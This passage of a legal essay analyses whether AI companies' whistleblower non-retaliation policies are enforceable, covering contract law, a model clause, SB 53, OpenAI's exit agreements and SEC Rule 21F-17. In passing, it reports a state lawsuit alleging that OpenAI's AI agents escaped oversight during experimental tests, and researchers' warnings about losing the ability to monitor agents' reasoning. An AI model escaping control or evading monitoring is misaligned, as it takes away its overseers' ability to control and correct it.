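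The policy's date could also matter, because the rule the court accepted in Dore bars evidence of an implied contract made before or at the same time as the signed one. An employee who signed in 2023 could argue that a policy published in 2026 changed the original terms. NYNEX guarded against this argument by stating that only a written agreement signed by both sides could alter at-will employment.

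### When the company changes the policy

Even if a policy becomes a contract, the company may be able to end it. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would reassign and retrain them if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan, and assured them that this condition was not an "easy out". In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. When former managers sued, Pacific Bell chose not to try to prove that such a change had occurred.

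In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that Pacific Bell did not have to keep its policy. An employer may end an indefinite policy if it does so after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and does not interfere with vested benefits such as pensions. The majority thought the condition about the business plan was too vague to determine how long the policy would last. It also reasoned that managers who kept working had accepted the new terms, just as they had accepted the old ones. Chief Justice George objected that this made an employer's promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise".

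An implied contract therefore helps with the enforcer test, because the employee can sue, but helps much less with the withdrawal test. Under *Asmus*, though, the promise is binding for as long as the policy remains in force. A company could not cancel its policy on Monday and fire someone on Tuesday for last week's report, because it would not have given reasonable notice.

A harder case would arise if a company gave six months' notice that it was ending its policy, then punished an employee for a report she made while the policy was in force. She could argue that she had already done what the company asked for in exchange for its protection. Someone who used OpenAI's anonymous hotline in 2025 could make the same argument about the ban on unmasking reporters, which OpenAI dropped in 2026. The managers in *Asmus* wanted their job security to continue, so the court did not have to decide whether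 a company can withdraw protection from a report already made.

A few states require more of the employer. Arizona's highest court ruled in 1999 that once a handbook term has become part of a contract, the employer can change it only if the employee agrees and gets something new in return. The court feared that an employer could otherwise change a term and fire the employee on the same day. California also limits *Asmus* to policies of indefinite duration. According to ELInfoNet's *California Court Rules Employer Had No Right to Eliminate Reduced Sales Quotas*, an appeals court let insurance agents go to trial in 2010 over whether their employer's policy had a definite duration. A non-retaliation policy with a fixed end date would be harder to withdraw early than one without.

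### Breach and the implied covenant

For the fourth premise, the employee has to show that the company acted because of her report. Even then, a court will enforce only what the company promised. Guz argued that Bechtel had closed his unit to get rid of poor performers without following its disciplinary rules. The court replied that Bechtel's policies did not limit its freedom to close a unit, whatever rules applied to individuals. An AI company that disbanded a safety team could also argue that its policies left it free to do so, unless they covered closing a team in retaliation. OpenAI's ban on "any adverse action" probably does, but the employee would still have to prove the motive.

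Guz also relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty in every contract not to deprive the other side unfairly of the contract's benefits. He claimed that it obliged Bechtel to follow its own policies even if his employment was at will. The court disagreed, because the covenant protects the terms that the parties agreed on and cannot add new ones. An employee therefore can't use the covenant to make a non-retaliation policy part of the contract, and doesn't need it if the policy is already included.

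The court left one exception open in a footnote. An employer might breach the covenant by firing an at-will employee merely to cheat her out of something she was clearly entitled to, such as pay she had already earned. This could help an employee whom an AI company fired to avoid handing over shares she had earned. Shares she would have earned the next year are harder to claim, because an at-will employee has no contractual right to another year of work.

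### Promissory estoppel

An employee who cannot prove a contract may turn to promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts can enforce a promise without a full contract. She generally has to show that the company made a clear promise, that she reasonably relied on it in a way the company could have foreseen, and that she suffered a loss from relying on it.

At-will employees often struggle to prove reliance. An employee who says she stayed because of the policy would probably have stayed anyway, and the company paid her for her work. Evidence that an employee gave up one job and refused others, as Weiner did, is much stronger.

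An employee who reports a danger because the company promised to protect her has a better argument. Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague falsified a safety test. She rereads the non-retaliation policy, tells her partner that it makes reporting safe, and files a report under her own name. The company fires her. She relied on the promise when she took the risk it was supposed to remove. The company can hardly say it did not foresee her reliance. OpenAI, for example, told staff in its 2024 policy that they had "a responsibility to speak up", and says in its current one that it expects them to report possible breaches of its policies.

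The company could argue that she would have reported the test anyway. A message to a friend saying that her conscience left her no choice would support that argument. A conscientious employee may therefore find it harder to prove reliance than a cautious one who checked the policy first. A clear disclaimer would be an even bigger obstacle. The reasoning in *Lobosco*, a contract case, applies equally well here because an employee who reads the promise and the disclaimer together will struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the promise alone.

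### OpenAI's policy under these rules

Suppose OpenAI fires an engineer in its San Francisco office for reporting that a launch skipped a required safety test. When she joined, she signed a letter stating that either side could end her employment at any time, for any reason, and that only a signed agreement could change this. Her handbook also states that company policies create no contractual rights. These terms are assumptions, modelled on NYNEX's.

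Her contract claim would very likely fail in California, because the signed clause contradicts the implied promise and rules out a later change by policy. In New York, the disclaimer alone would probably defeat the claim. Promissory estoppel would not help much in either state, since both documents state that she should not rely on the policy in this way. She would need protection from a statute or some other source.

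Suppose instead that she signed no such letter and received no such disclaimer. OpenAI's current policy has no disclaimer or at-will clause, so the outcome would depend largely on what the policy promises. OpenAI tells employees that it "will protect you from Retaliation" and refers to "your rights under this policy". That wording, together with the policy's detailed definition of retaliation, is much more definite than NYNEX's assurance. It is also more like a promise than OpenAI's 2024 statement that it "does not tolerate" retaliation. The policy is long and formal, and it applies to all personnel, much like the Bechtel documents that the California court thought could bind the company.

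A California court would therefore probably let her claim go to trial, but she might still lose. State law would presume that her employment was at will, and OpenAI could argue that the policy is merely an instruction to managers, since the only penalty it mentions is discipline for the person who retaliates. The policy's references to "you" and "your rights" weaken that argument.

In New York she would also have to show that she relied on the policy when she took the job. She could not show this if she joined in 2023, before OpenAI had published any whistleblowing policy. Her position would be much closer to Weiner's if she joined in 2026 after a recruiter sent her the policy, and she turned down another offer because of it.

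If the handbook had a disclaimer but the engineer had not signed an at-will clause, the result in California would be uncertain. The court would ask how prominent the disclaimer was and whether it covered all company policies or only denied a guarantee of continued employment. Personal assurances could also help her, as they helped Foley. For example, she could rely on an email from a senior executive telling her that she would not lose her job for reporting the skipped test. But if she had signed an at-will clause as strict as the one in the first example, that email might not be enough unless it counted as a signed agreement.

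## How a company can bind itself

The San Francisco engineer in the last example would lose her contract claim because she had signed a letter that kept her employment at will. A company that wants employees to be able to enforce its promise can put the promise in the letter they sign. It can also make the promise to a union, its shareholders or a public authority, but then someone other than the injured employee usually controls enforcement.

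### A clause in the employment contract

An express clause avoids most of the difficulties of an implied contract, because both sides sign it. Employment can remain at-will, as long as the contract makes an exception for retaliation. But whether an employee can use the clause depends on its details.

The most important part of a non-retaliation clause is its scope. It should cover serious dangers as well as violations of law, so that it protects a tester who warns that a lawful release could help someone make a biological weapon. A company can easily include reports to managers, the board and public authorities. Including independent safety organisations is harder, because the company will worry about what they learn, but it could list particular organisations that have signed confidentiality agreements. The clause should also require only that the employee reasonably believes there is a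 violation or danger.

In an ordinary contract case, the employee must prove that the company acted because of her report, even though the company holds most of the evidence. The clause can shift part of this burden to the company by adopting the standard in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Once an employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

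A company usually grants shares under separate documents that may let it cancel or restrict them, so the non-retaliation clause should also appear in the equity agreement and override any conflicting terms. If the shares do not trade publicly, the company can also hurt a former employee by excluding her from the share sales it organises. The clause should forbid that too.

If the contract doesn't set a sum for breach, damages could be small. Contract law mainly compensates a dismissed employee for lost pay, less what she earns or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. A good AI researcher may find another well-paid job within weeks and have little to claim. A California court also won't order an employer to rehire someone merely because it broke a contract. A fixed payment, such as a year's salary, gives the company a reason to keep its promise. California courts generally enforce such a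 term unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties signed, so the contract should explain why the real harm would be hard to measure.

In California, a company that promises to pay an employee's legal fees if she sues and wins could leave her owing its fees if she loses. When a contract awards fees to only one side if it wins, section 1717 of the state's Civil Code gives the other side the same right. The company can probably avoid that risk by promising to pay for her lawyer up to a set amount, whoever wins.

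Finally, the contract should require both the company and the employee to sign any change. It also has to protect employees who refuse to sign, because an at-will employer could otherwise tell them to sign the new version or leave.

### A model clause

A short version might read:

1. The Employee may report information that she reasonably believes shows a violation of law, a breach of the Company's published safety commitments, or a substantial danger to the public from the Company's technology. She may report it to her managers, the board, any public authority or a safety organisation listed in Schedule A, including in the course of her ordinary work.
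2. The Company will not dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise disadvantage the Employee because of such a report, during or after her employment. Nor will it cancel her vested equity or restrict its sale for that reason.
3. If the Company dismisses the Employee, it will give her its reasons in writing within seven days. If she shows that a report contributed to any action against her, the Company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.
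4. The Employee may take a dispute to court or to an arbitrator whom both sides choose. If the Company has broken this clause, it will pay her lost earnings and equity, plus twelve months' salary for the harm to her career. It will pay her legal fees up to the limit in Schedule B, whatever the outcome.
5. This clause overrides any conflicting agreement or policy. Only a document that both sides sign can change it, and the Company will not penalise the Employee for refusing to sign.

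A lawyer would add definitions and rules on trade secrets, but even this version passes the four tests. It passes the duty test because it states what the company must not do, and the enforcer test because the employee can sue. The last paragraph satisfies the withdrawal test for everyone who has signed, though the company could leave the clause out of contracts with future recruits. A court or independent arbitrator provides the outside remedy.

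OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows what such a clause could change. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI denied this, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and stood by its finding that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

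OpenAI's policy bans retaliation for internal warnings, but it does not treat METR as an outside authority. Under the model clause, Korbak's communications with METR could also be protected if METR was on the list and he was reporting something he reasonably believed to be dangerous. It would not matter that talking to METR was his job. The reason he says OpenAI gave for firing him would be strong evidence that those reports contributed to his dismissal. To win, OpenAI would then have to identify the policy he broke and prove that it would have fired him for that alone.

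The clause might not help Jasmine Wang, another of the three. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports her account that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and told the company within minutes. Because opening an email is not a safety report, she would have a claim under the clause only if she could show that her safety reports contributed to the dismissal, even if firing her was an absurd overreaction.

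### Collective agreements

A just-cause rule would suit Wang's situation better, because arbitrators normally expect the employer to prove that it had a good reason, and the employee doesn't have to prove a retaliatory motive. Unions commonly negotiate this rule into their contract with the employer (a collective agreement), which the employer cannot change on its own during the contract's term. An outside arbitrator usually makes the final decision and can order reinstatement.

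Most research engineers at US companies could join a union with bargaining rights. The National Labor Relations Act covers professional employees but excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. Courts also exclude managers who set company policy. A union contract might therefore cover the members of a safety team but not the person who leads it.

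An employer can't create this protection alone, because federal law forbids it to set up or control a union. Its employees must first choose one. The employer can agree not to oppose their campaign and to recognise the union once a majority has signed up. It must then bargain in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept a just-cause rule.

Organising at AI labs has focused on issues other than retaliation. In April 2025 the press reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to military uses of the company's technology. The Alphabet Workers Union had organised staff at Google's parent company since 2021, but it had no agreement covering Google's own engineers. By the end of 2025 no American frontier developer had announced a collective agreement for its researchers.

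Even under a collective bargaining agreement, the union usually decides whether to take a case to arbitration. It might decline to fund the case of a researcher whose warnings threatened her colleagues' jobs or shares. A model clause in her own contract would let her pursue the case without the union, so she is better protected with both.

### Corporate charters

A company could instead put its promise in its corporate charter, the founding document it files with a state. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, who can include employees.

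But those employees have no standing to enforce this duty, so a court will not hear their claim. Under Delaware law, the public benefit provisions do not give directors a duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing requirement. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

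*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critical assessment by the public-interest coalition Not For Private Gain, reports that OpenAI's nonprofit held 26% of the business in October 2025, worth about $130 billion. At that valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI listed its shares, some long-serving employees might reach the $2 million threshold, but they would be suing over how directors had balanced competing interests, which is a poor substitute for a claim about one person's dismissal.

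A company could write a specific ban on retaliation into its charter, also called its certificate of incorporation. Changing the charter would normally take votes by the board and the shareholders, so the ban would be harder to withdraw than a policy. OpenAI publishes a separate statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which includes a commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Not For Private Gain argues that this commitment would bind the operating company legally only if it were part of the certificate of incorporation. The same reasoning applies to a promise about staff. Even with a ban in its certificate, the company should give employees an explicit right to sue, which is simpler to do in an employment contract.

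### Undertakings to attorneys general

OpenAI has already made commitments to public officials that it cannot withdraw alone. When it reorganised its business in October 2025, it wanted assurance that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object. Both negotiated conditions, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI covers matters such as who appoints directors and when a nonprofit safety committee can stop a model's release. The Attorney General can enforce it, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement can end only if both parties consent in writing. But none of its 28 numbered paragraphs mentions retaliation or whistleblowing.

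The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also don't protect employees from retaliation. They mention employees only to say that the nonprofit may call on the operating company's staff for help. An attorney general could argue that punishing researchers who take warnings to the safety committee undermines that committee. That argument would be weak as a claim for breach of the California memorandum, which states that it contains all the agreed terms.

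In its agreement with OpenAI, California could have asked for a ban on retaliation and for notice before the company changed its whistleblowing policy. The state already gets 21 days' notice of certain changes to OpenAI's ownership and mission. A ban would have given the state a direct claim, but employees would have depended on officials to bring it unless the agreement let them sue too. Attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI because of its nonprofit, and they may not have the same leverage over other developers. They have already agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation, but the company could still offer to amend the agreement, or accept a ban as part of a settlement of a later case.

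### Deception law

An AI company that recruits researchers with a false promise of protection from retaliation might violate section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads people about something that matters to their decisions, and it has used this power to protect workers. In 2017, Uber paid $20 million to settle the FTC's claim that it had exaggerated how much drivers would earn. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so the researchers could not sue under it themselves.

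California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it covers a company's statements about how it treats workers as well as claims about its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian activist accused Nike of lying in press releases and letters to universities about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the statements were part of a public debate and therefore protected as free speech. The California Supreme Court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech, because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to maintain sales, and it allowed the case to go ahead. Nike settled in 2003, so no court decided whether its claims were false.

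Kasky could sue without having lost anything. Since California's voters changed the law in 2004, a private person can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A dismissed researcher would often struggle to show that a misleading statement caused her loss. If the company had kept her vested shares, she might be able to get them back, but the law does not give private claimants ordinary damages. The attorney general doesn't have to show a personal loss and can seek civil penalties.

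California is now using this law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its agents had escaped. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to change its practices and take away its profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Florida had sued in June under its own deceptive-practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These cases concern product safety and cyberattacks, but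 they show that states are willing to sue over a company's published safety statements.

It would be harder to bring a deception case over retaliation, because a company that fires one person for a report may have broken its promise without having lied when it made it. A pattern of retaliation would be better evidence of deception, as would an internal message showing that executives never meant to follow the policy. Claims about past conduct are easier to test. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had not terminated, and does not terminate, any employees for raising concerns, according to Financial Express. If a court found that OpenAI had fired Korbak for his warnings, that statement would be false. A state would still have to show that the statement was commercial speech and likely to mislead the people it reached.

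### Investor suits

Investors can sue over false statements under federal securities law if the statements affected the price at which they traded. They have had little success suing over codes of ethics. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's standards of conduct. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the code was aspirational and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. The court warned that if such codes counted as factual claims, almost any executive misconduct could become securities fraud.

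In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another federal appeals court reached a similar result. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors about its policies for complying with the law and its commitment to integrity. Regulators later found serious failures and stopped the company from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans. The court thought the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to treat as assurance that Cigna was following the rules.

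An investor suit over OpenAI's statement that it "strictly prohibits Retaliation" would probably fail for the same reason. The statement sets a rule for staff but doesn't claim that everyone follows it. More specific statements carry more risk for a company. In 2014, the court that later decided *Singh* let investors sue a Chinese solar company that had described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams without disclosing serious pollution problems. If an AI company reported that an outside firm had investigated all twelve of last year's retaliation complaints, investors could check that claim and sue if it was false and had affected the share price. This is another reason to want the published results that AIWI asks for. Any damages would go to the investors, not the employee.

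### Putting the promise in a safety framework

California's SB 53 can turn some voluntary commitments into legal duties. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It can also face a penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

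Suppose OpenAI added this sentence to its framework: "We will not retaliate against anyone who reports a catastrophic risk to our safety committee or to METR." California could probably enforce that promise. SB 53 defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and requires it to cover internal governance. Protecting people who report failures fits both descriptions. OpenAI would have a weak argument that a rule about dismissals belongs to employment policy, because it chose to put the rule in a document the law requires it to follow. A promise covering every workplace complaint would be harder to defend as part of the framework, because most complaints have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

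Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the money does not go to the employee. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue. The developer can remove the promise without the state's approval, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The promise therefore passes the duty test and has a public enforcer, but it is easy to withdraw and does not compensate an employee who suffers retaliation.

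A plausible complaint does not automatically lead to enforcement. In February 2026, an AI watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported that the dispute could become the first test of the law, while OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The watchdog group could not ask a court to impose the penalty.

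The rule still helps employees indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now violates state law. If OpenAI's framework required the skipped safety test in the earlier example, the engineer who reported the skipped test would be reporting a legal violation, and section 1102.5 would protect her. Similarly, if the framework banned retaliation, a colleague who told the Attorney General that the company had punished the engineer would also be reporting a legal violation.

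### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control, none of which concerns retaliation: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

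If Trump's AI safety accord had included a promise to staff, that promise would not have been enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies points to the accord's statement that "we believe each company should implement" the controls. He says the law required his agreements to be ones that officials could monitor and enforce, and a government lawyer would have struck out "believe" and "should". The only commitment the companies make with the word "will" is to meet regularly to develop standards.

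By contrast, a company that put the same controls in its SB 53 framework would owe California a legal duty to follow them. The accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will adopt its measures later.

### Why a company might refuse

Cost is one reason for a company to prefer a policy it can change. A guide to SB 53 for company lawyers on Mondaq warns that whistleblower litigation can be expensive once the employer has to prove independent reasons for its conduct, and advises checking employment insurance. The model clause would expose the company to similar costs from claims by a wider group of staff, but the company can limit the fixed payment and the legal fees in advance. A year's salary for an occasional successful claim would be a small expense for a frontier developer, which could avoid most of it by not retaliating.

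Leaks are a more serious worry, especially when a researcher sends model details to an outside evaluator. The company can require secure channels and protect researchers only when they share what is needed to explain the danger. These limits would not prevent every mistake, and people could reasonably disagree about how much detail an evaluator needs. In OpenAI's dispute, for example, the researchers said in their letter that Mikita Balesni, the third researcher, had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An arbitrator could decide in private whether he had removed enough.

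Losing discretion over dismissals is probably the hardest part for a company to accept. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by writing that it "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust". Managers may have good reasons to distrust someone without being able to prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An employee who expects to lose her job could also file a safety report to make herself harder to fire. The reasonable-belief requirement would screen out some of those reports, and the company could answer others with dated records of poor performance, but a few people would keep jobs they should have lost.

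That seems acceptable for staff whose work is to find dangers in the company's models. Their warnings are most valuable when executives would rather not hear them, which is also when executives are most likely to lose trust in the person giving them. A company unwilling to accept the clause for everyone could start with its safety researchers and use the ordinary preponderance standard, under which it would only have to show that its explanation was more likely true than not. It would give up some discretion, but its researchers could sue if it broke its promise.

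## Agreements that silence employees, and the rules that void them

An employee with a good non-retaliation clause can still get into trouble for speaking if another document she signed forbids it. Companies usually present such documents when an employee joins and wants the job, or leaves and wants her severance pay or shares. Some terms may be void, but she may not know which, and the company has little reason to tell her.

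### Three kinds of clause

A confidentiality clause, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, limits the information an employee may share. A non-disparagement clause limits criticism, even if it is true and based only on public facts. In a release, the employee gives up legal claims against the company, usually in return for money.

A company can use any of these agreements to punish people who report problems, even if it never dismisses them. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI developer and then tells a regulator that the developer skipped a safety test. The company can sue her for breach of confidentiality, and even a weak lawsuit would cost her a lot in legal fees. If she calls the company reckless in an interview, it can cite the non-disparagement clause and demand that she return her severance pay. If her manager had demoted her for an earlier warning, signing a release would usually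 end her right to sue over the demotion.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI used all three clauses together. It told departing employees that they had to sign a general release to keep their vested equity. The paperwork also banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from revealing that the ban existed. AIWI traces the threat to equity to 2017. Almost nobody outside the company knew, because the people who had signed could not talk about it.

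OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. Its original terms allowed 60 days, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a commentary on documents that the news site Vox obtained, describes a company lawyer holding a former employee to seven days and discouraging them from consulting an attorney. OpenAI extended the deadline when people objected. When they objected to the threat of cancellation, it threatened instead to exclude them from future share sales, which might have left them unable to sell their equity.

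Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. In a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, he wrote that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The press estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He explained that he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he was not completely free to speak.

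Vox's Kelsey Piper published the exit terms on 17 May. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that included the power to cancel equity.

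On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It told the press it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Under that exception, anyone who had negotiated a promise from OpenAI not to disparage them would still be barred from disparaging OpenAI.

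It is unclear how many former employees OpenAI released from non-disparagement clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to "a majority" of past employees. AIWI counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. The rest may not have wanted to discuss it.

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. After a public discussion in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had signed such terms were free to say that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against those raising safety concerns.

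### Whether these promises bind the companies

Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's letters were legally binding, because nobody had signed a new agreement and former employees had given nothing in return, which lawyers call a lack of consideration. But if California law governs the exit agreement, a letter stating "we release you from the non-disparagement clause" would be enough, because under section 1541 of the state's Civil Code a written release ends an obligation even without new consideration. Mowshowitz also questioned whether the letter's author had authority to bind OpenAI, but the company would struggle to disown a letter that its spokesperson and chief strategy officer had publicly confirmed.

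It is unclear whether OpenAI released anyone. In its public statement it said "we'll release" former employees, which could mean it had not yet done so. According to CNBC, OpenAI said in the letter that it would not enforce the terms, while Mowshowitz reads the letter as saying only that the company did not "intend" to. A promise not to enforce a clause, unlike a release, leaves the clause in the contract. A statement of intention is weaker still, since a company can change its mind. As AIWI reports it, McCandlish's statement was also a promise not to enforce.

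A former employee who relied on such a promise could still use promissory estoppel. She might have unusually good evidence, because she could show that she had kept quiet for years and criticised the company only after receiving its letter. OpenAI would have great difficulty punishing her for what she said before it withdrew the promise. It would have a better chance of enforcing the clause against later statements if it first announced that it would do so, particularly if she had not yet spoken.

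The lack of consideration may be a bigger problem for OpenAI's original agreements, because letting someone keep what she already owns gives her nothing new. OpenAI could reply that its equity documents had always required a release from anyone who wanted to keep their units. But few people told to sign a "release of claims" would expect a lifelong ban on criticism, and even a lawyer who defended most of OpenAI's practices to Mowshowitz thought this went too far. No court has ruled on the agreements.

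OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by giving each person a one-page release signed by an officer. It should also promise not to exclude critics from share sales, an issue the May letter did not mention.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint they had filed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, reports their allegations that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could expose workers to penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to large penalties. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement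 terms from its departure process.

Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the whistleblowers' letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI to say by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The second question was the most revealing, because employees should not need their employer's permission to report it to the authorities.

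According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated without announcing it. But without a public order, other AI companies can't learn from this complaint how the SEC views terms like OpenAI's.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The complaint's strongest legal basis was Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under it, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communication. The rule has an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

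The SEC does not have to show that a company silenced anyone. In 2015 it brought its first case of this kind against KBR, an engineering contractor that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any witness who had failed to contact it because of the statement, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

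The rule covers private companies because it applies to any "person", and private companies also sell securities to investors. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing employees file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC objected because the prospect of an award encourages people to report. The OpenAI whistleblowers described a similar waiver, so their complaint was plausible even though OpenAI was private.

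Later that month, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. It had forbidden employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. To receive their deferred compensation, about 400 departing employees had to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The firm had issued a policy telling staff they could speak to regulators, but left the restrictions in its agreements for years afterwards. This case weakens OpenAI's reply to the 2024 complaint, because a good whistleblower policy does not excuse a contract that contradicts it.

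J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with customers, not employees. The agreements required customers who received settlements or credits above $1,000 to keep them confidential. Customers could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it first. A clause that only allows an employee to "respond to lawful inquiries" has the same defect.

Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, not warnings about AI risk in general. It covers an employee who tells the SEC that her company misled investors about its safety tests. She is not protected by the rule if she tells a public health agency that a model could assist in making a biological weapon, or if she tells the SEC the same thing without any connection to a possible securities violation. The rule also does not cover reports to journalists or to METR.

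Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, and the penalty does not compensate the employee. But if a company sues her for contacting the SEC, she can use the rule as a defence, because section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act separately protects her against dismissal.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

AI companies have many real trade secrets, such as model weights and training methods, and an employee may have to reveal some of them to explain a danger. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, she is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she may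 give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal.

Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. An employer must mention it in any agreement about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. If the employer does neither and later sues the employee for taking trade secrets, it cannot recover double damages or legal fees from her under the federal statute. The immunity applies whether or not the employer mentioned it.

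This immunity would not have covered the researcher Tomek Korbak's exchanges with METR, which is neither a government body nor his lawyer. An employee who tells an official about a danger that breaks no law has no immunity either, since she is not reporting a suspected violation. The statute also refers only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. A court would probably be reluctant to let the company avoid the immunity like that, but the text does not settle the point.

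Employees may also have to prove that they qualify. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the outset, because he had not yet shown that he took the documents only to report a suspected violation. An employee at an AI company would be safer describing the evidence to a lawyer before copying any files.

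### California's limits on silence

California restricts these clauses more broadly. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars employers from adopting or enforcing rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government, and section 232.5 bars them from making employees keep quiet about working conditions. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.

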